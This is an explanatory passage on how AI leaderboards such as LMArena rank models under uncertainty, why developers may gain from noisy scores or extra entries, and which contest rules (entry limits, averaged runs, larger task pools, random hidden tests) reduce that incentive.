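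LMArena acknowledged that this rule gave high ranks to uncertain scores and replaced it on 14 November 2025. The board now sorts entries by score and shows a "rank spread" beside each one, the range from the best to the worst rank that the intervals allow. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists no further change to the rule up to 26 October 2026, and the boards from November still show both columns.

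The old rule could change a model's rank greatly. On one of Arena's smaller boards in November 2026, a Moonshot entry scored 1,475 points, plus or minus 25, from 572 votes. It was 53rd by score, with a rank spread from 9th to 110th. The old rule would have placed it 9th, ahead of an OpenAI entry that scored 1,488, plus or minus 7.

Sorting by the lower bound instead favors models with more votes, and would have put the Moonshot entry about 78th. This rule subtracts about 21 points from a model's score at 1,000 votes, 12 at 3,000 and 7 at 10,000, according to the formula for Arena's standard error. If a new model with 1,000 votes is exactly as good as an established one with 10,000, the new model ranks higher about 90% of the time under the upper bound, 50% under the plain score and 10% under the lower bound.

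A lower bound can suit a cautious buyer who would rather miss a good new model than adopt a poor one. An upper bound helps decide which entries need more votes, since an entry with a high upper bound may yet prove to be the best. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* used a simpler rule for this purpose, showing new models to visitors more often until they had 3,000 votes. For a public ranking, both bounds mix an entry's quality with its number of votes. Shrinkage also allows for uncertainty, but it pulls scores towards a typical value instead of always up or always down.

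Sorting by score doesn't protect readers from luck either. In December 2025, the top entry on one Arena text board had only 179 votes, a margin of error of 47 points and a rank spread from 1st to 38th. The rank spread is therefore the more informative column, but it isn't a 95% interval for the rank, because Arena builds it from separate score intervals without correcting for the number of entries. If two entries have equal standard errors and independent noise, their 95% intervals stop overlapping when the gap between their scores reaches 2.77 times the standard error of that gap. This is about as strict as a Bonferroni correction for nine comparisons, but a board of 427 models has 90,951 pairs.

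A corrected test can still give the same answer. On Arena's main text board of 18 November 2026, three entries had a rank spread that included first place:

| Developer | Score and margin | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1 to 3 |
| Google | 1,522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1 to 3 |
| Meta | 1,511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1 to 8 |

The Meta entry was 11 points behind the runner-up, or about 2.8 standard errors. That would be a clear difference in a single test, but a Bonferroni correction for 426 rivals requires about 3.7, so the entry remains a possible winner. The fourth-placed entry was 15 points behind the runner-up, or about 3.8 standard errors, which is just enough to rule it out. The possible winners are therefore the same three entries. Sorting by lower bound would have put the runner-up first by one point.

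Xu and colleagues recommend publishing rank ranges and corrected scores alongside the usual ranking. A buyer who sees that any of three entries could be the best can choose among them on other grounds, such as price. The Meta entry's listed prices were twice those of the two Google entries, so a buyer had a good reason to rule it out without knowing which of the three was best.

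## Do leaderboards encourage developers to gamble, and which rules would change that?

In theory, leaderboards do encourage developers to gamble. A developer whose model trails can raise its chance of first place by making the model's score noisier, without making the model any better. There seems to be no published evidence that an AI developer has done this on purpose, perhaps because entering more variants is an easier way to get a high score by luck.

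Suppose an entry's true score is 2 points below that of its only rival, and both measured scores have normal noise with a standard error of 1. The weaker entry wins 8% of the time. If its developer raised its standard error to 4, it would win 31% of the time. The developer of the better entry has the opposite incentive, because extra noise would make that entry less likely to win.

One formula covers both cases. If the highest rival score is $T$, an entry with true score $\mu$ and standard error $s$ beats it with probability

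$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu - T}{s}\right).$$

More noise moves this probability towards 50%, which helps an entry only if $\mu$ is below $T$, meaning the entry would lose without luck.

Nearly every entry on a crowded leaderboard is in that position. The highest score among nine equally good rivals averages 1.5 standard errors above their true score, so even an entry slightly better than all of them needs some luck to rank first. In the table, the rivals' standard error stays at 1.

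| Rivals | Entry's true score, compared with each rival's | Chance of first place with a standard error of 1 | Chance with a standard error of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 points behind | 8% | 31% |
| 1 | 2 points ahead | 92% | 69% |
| 9 | Equal | 10% | 36% |
| 9 | 1 point ahead | 34% | 45% |
| 9 | 2 points ahead | 67% | 55% |

Gambling helps a developer here because finishing last is no worse than finishing second. If all ten developers of equally good models gamble, each again has a 10% chance of winning, but the winner's score is inflated by 6.2 points instead of 1.5.

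### Risk-taking in tournaments

Economists have studied this incentive in promotions, patent races and fund management. *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests* shows that contestants should prefer a riskier performance when fewer than half of them can win, and a safer one when more than half can. *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* (Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler, 2004) adds that a contestant in a weak position should maximise variability, one in a strong position should minimise it, and one in between sometimes does best with a moderate amount.

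The number of rivals also matters. Dekel and Scotchmer (1999), in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, asked whether risk-taking spreads through a population when only the winner of each group reproduces. It may not in small groups. In one of their examples, a safe option always yields 1, while a risky one yields 2.5 a third of the time and 0.25 otherwise, so both average 1. The risky player wins 33% of the time whether it faces one safe rival or three, which is less than an equal share in the first case (50%) but more in the second (25%). Dekel and Scotchmer prove that in large enough groups, the option most likely to produce very high results takes over. The result is weaker when the whole population competes in a single contest.

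Gambling can also reduce the effort that contestants put into real improvement. *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (Hvide, 2002) models contestants who choose both their effort and their risk, and finds that they settle on too much risk and little effort. Real improvement raises the chance of winning less when scores are noisier. If two equal rivals' scores each have a standard error of 1, one extra point of true score raises a contestant's chance of winning from 50% to 76%. If each has a standard error of 4, the chance rises only to 57%.

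Hvide's remedy is to give the top prize to the most moderate result, which leads to high effort and low risk. A leaderboard could hardly adopt this rule, because developers would have a reason to hold back their best models.

Dividing the prize among several contestants may not help either. *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025) finds that giving everything to the winner produces the most effort under a wide range of assumptions about the cost of effort, even when contestants choose their own risk. This is compatible with Hvide's result, since a single prize can produce more effort than a divided one and still produce less than a contest without gambling. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), which models a race that unfolds over time, instead finds that a single prize is best only if the organiser's budget is small. In that race, a follower who isn't far behind stays in and relies on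 a risky move to catch up.

### Forecasting contests reward exaggeration

Gambling is easiest when contestants can choose what to report. Forecasting contests usually score each probability by how close it came to the outcome. A forecaster paid according to a suitable score does best by reporting honestly, but most contests reward only the top few. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler show that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically report probabilities closer to zero or one than they believe.

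Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example with two forecasters who put the chance of an event at 80% and 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she considers 20% likely. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if it happens, which she considers 80% likely.

With three contestants, the best forecaster may have no chance of winning. In *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) imagine an event that has a 50% chance of happening. Alice says 50%, Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice can win only by changing her correct forecast.

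At least one contestant has admitted to such tactics. Andrew Landgraf won Kaggle's 2017 contest to predict college basketball results. Witkowski and colleagues report that he told Kaggle he had modelled his rivals' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no rule can make honesty strictly the best policy if it always picks the same winner from the same forecasts and outcomes. A lottery can. For independent events, their method awards one point per event, and forecaster $i$ among $n$ receives it with probability

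$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(1 + S_i - \text{average score of the others}\Big),$$

where $S_i$ is the forecaster's score between 0 and 1. The forecaster with the most points wins. A higher score always improves the chance of a point, so honest forecasts are best.

The lottery itself adds a lot of noise. If one of 100 forecasters is always right and the other 99 are always wrong, the perfect one has only a 2% chance of winning each point. After 200 events she would have about four points, and the luckiest of the others would probably have about six. The guarantee that Frongillo and colleagues prove for this lottery requires about 440,000 events for a 95% chance of choosing someone within 0.1 of the best accuracy. If everyone were honest, choosing the highest score would require about 1,500. Their alternative limits how much a small change in a forecast can alter the chance of winning. Forecasts are then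 only approximately honest, but the number of events needed grows with the number of forecasters at the same rate as if everyone were honest.

### Do AI developers gamble on purpose?

Pass/fail benchmarks leave less room for gambling than forecasting contests, because making a model's answers less consistent doesn't make its score on new tasks any noisier. A developer could gain a little by making its model succeed on different tasks from the leader. Suppose two entries' true scores are 2 points apart, and both are tested on the same 500 tasks, each with a standard error of 1.8 points. The weaker entry wins 16% of the time if the errors in the two scores have a correlation of 0.36, and 22% of the time if they are uncorrelated. Partial credit and repeated runs on fixed tasks leave more room for gambling.

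Developers take risks in training when they try an untested method, which may produce a much better or much worse model, but that gamble changes the model's true score rather than the noise in its measurement.

In the documented cases, developers exploited luck by getting more chances at a high score, rather than by making their scores more variable. Meta tested 27 private variants on Arena, and the Higgs contest team submitted repeatedly. Publishing the best of several runs has the same effect. Kimi-K3's score varied about twice as much between runs as GPT-6 Astra's, but nothing suggests that its developer intended this.

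Submitting more entries can help a developer as much as submitting a noisier one. Against nine equal rivals, five identical copies of a model give the developer a 5 in 14 chance of first place, or 36%, the same as one entry with four times the usual noise. The copies are also simpler to produce, and one can still win if another does badly.

Hays and colleagues simulated such copies, treating Arena's published scores on 1 January 2026 as the true scores. One extra copy moved some models up seven or more places. The gains were larger in categories with about 30 or fewer votes per pair of models, such as coding.

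Developers may also dislike risk. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, model a cautious developer who invests in improving a benchmark score without knowing whether the work will pay off. The organiser should then give noisy test items less weight. In the simplest case, the best weight is

$$w \cdot \frac{x}{x + r s},$$

where $w$ is the item's value to society, $x$ is how easily developers can improve on it, $s$ is its noise variance and $r$ is the developer's dislike of risk.

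When Haupt and colleagues consider two developers racing for first place, the penalty on noise can become a bonus. A large enough prize makes both developers put more effort into the race than the improvement is worth, and noisier items weaken the incentive to do so. But these developers choose only their effort. If they could also choose how noisy their scores are, an organiser who favoured noisy items might encourage them to gamble.

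### Comparing the rules

Organisers can reduce the reward for luck in several ways, each with its own cost.

| Rule | Main cost | Who is disadvantaged | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of entries | Fewer chances to find a better variant | Developers without their own testers | Kaggle's basketball contest: two per participant |
| Publication of every result | Some developers may stay away | Developers that experiment openly | Arena, for public models only |
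| Average over a set number of runs | More computing | Developers of expensive agents, if they pay | *FinancialAuditBench*: eight attempts per task |
| Same tasks for every entry | Developers may all pursue the same skills | Specialised models | HELM and SWE-bench |
| Larger task pool | Writing and running more tasks | Organisers and developers with small budgets | WildBench: 988 tasks |
| Shared first places | No single winner | Developers with a small but real lead | Arena until November 2025 |
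| Random hidden tests | Noisier scores that outsiders can't check | Developers with few private tests of their own | In part, NIST's programme and LiveBench |

Limiting each developer to one entry removes the advantage of extra tries, such as the 13 points that the best of 27 identical variants gains on Arena. It doesn't reduce the noise in the remaining entry, so developers can still gamble.

Having fewer contestants can also reduce gambling. In Hvide and Kristiansen's *Risk Taking in Selection Contests* (2000), a strong contestant beats a weak one if both play safe, but either can take a gamble that yields the best possible result or the worst. Suppose half of all contestants are strong, and a gamble succeeds 20% of the time for a weak contestant and 30% for a strong one. With two contestants, nobody gambles and a strong one wins 75% of the time. With three, a weak contestant has only an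 8% chance of winning if everyone plays safe, so weak contestants gamble and a strong one wins only 66.5% of the time. Hvide and Kristiansen also note that if contestants could add unlimited noise without penalty, the winner would be random.

A submission fee would discourage extra entries too. *Submission Fees in Risk-Taking Contests* (Whitmeyer, 2021) shows that an organiser who wants to maximise the top performance should charge one. On an AI leaderboard, a fee would burden academic laboratories most.

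Hays and colleagues propose a more flexible rule, called You-Rank-We-Rank, in which developers rank their own models. The leaderboard then caps each model's score at the lowest score of any model its developer ranked above it. If a developer enters two identical copies, the second can never finish above the first, so the extra copy brings almost no advantage. Because the rule can penalise a developer who honestly misjudges which model is better, Hays and colleagues suggest ignoring the developer's order once the votes clearly separate two models.

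**Publishing every result** lets readers correct the best score for luck. It also gives developers a reason not to gamble, because very bad results become public too. Arena's rule doesn't cover unreleased variants.

Averaging repeated runs of each entry reduces run-to-run noise. In the example with two entries 2 points apart, if all the noise came from the runs, averaging 16 runs of each would reduce the noisy entry's standard error from 4 points to 1 and its rival's from 1 to 0.25. The weaker entry's chance of winning would fall from 31% to 3%. The organiser must fix the number of runs beforehand, or developers could stop after a lucky run. More runs don't reduce the noise from the choice of tasks.

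Giving every entry the same tasks cancels some of the luck in comparisons, but it also gives every developer the same target. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) shows that a common benchmark can lead competing developers to invest in the same capabilities, when competition would otherwise encourage them to differ.

**Larger task pools** reduce both inflation and the reward for gambling, but Xu and colleagues calculate that halving the winner's inflation takes about four times as many tasks when the leaders are equally good. For the two entries on 500 tasks, raising the number to 2,000 would cut the weaker one's chance of winning from 22% to 6% if their noise is uncorrelated. Adding tasks takes work as well as computing, and HELM, a broad set of language-model tests, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

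Developers gain much less from a tiny lucky lead if entries share first place when the data can't tell them apart. But this rule can reward noise if some entries have less data than others. Suppose an entry's true score is 4 points below the leader's, and the two share first place unless the leader's measured lead exceeds 1.96 times the standard error of the difference. If both scores have a standard error of 1, the weaker entry shares first place 19% of the time. If the weaker entry's standard error is 4 and the leader's is still 1, it does so 84% of the time. Arena's old ranking by upper bounds had a similar weakness. Organisers who use this rule should therefore give every contender the same number of tasks and runs, or set a maximum standard error.

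### Random hidden tests

*Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, uses randomness to broaden what developers work on. An organiser rarely knows every skill that matters to society. If it publishes a fixed list of tasks, a developer has no reason to improve anything else. The paper proves that a fixed list that omits some relevant tasks cannot guarantee the best outcome for society.

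One proposal is for the organiser to announce the scoring method but draw the tasks at random after the developer has finished its model. The developer then does best by improving the model's average performance on everything it thinks might appear. This can include skills that the organiser doesn't know how to test, but only if the developer overestimates what the organiser knows. A developer that correctly guesses the range of tasks can still specialise in them.

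Each round also reveals more about the test. In Truong and colleagues' model, if the organiser reveals ten tasks per round from 400 possible ones, the upper limit on the loss from specialisation reaches half of its maximum after 40 rounds. They also simulated 200 rounds with tasks based on MMLU-Pro, where the organiser initially knew four of eight skills. The loss kept growing if the organiser never added the missing skills, but rose and then fell if it did. Results were worst when the organiser published every task and rarely made updates.

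Small random tests have a serious drawback when developers compete for first place, because a weaker entry can win by luck. If two entries have true scores of 80% and 78%, their results are uncorrelated, and a coin toss settles ties, the weaker one wins 49% of the time on a single task and 22% of the time on 500. Truong and colleagues model a developer who wants the highest expected score, so this noise doesn't affect its choices. A developer who cares only about first place would see a small test as a good chance to gamble.

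Hidden tests therefore need several hundred tasks per round, drawn from a pool that the organiser keeps expanding. NIST hides its data from developers and LiveBench updates its tasks monthly, so each already does part of this. Outsiders can't check tasks that stay secret, but an organiser could publish each set after replacing it, although this would show developers what kind of tasks to expect.
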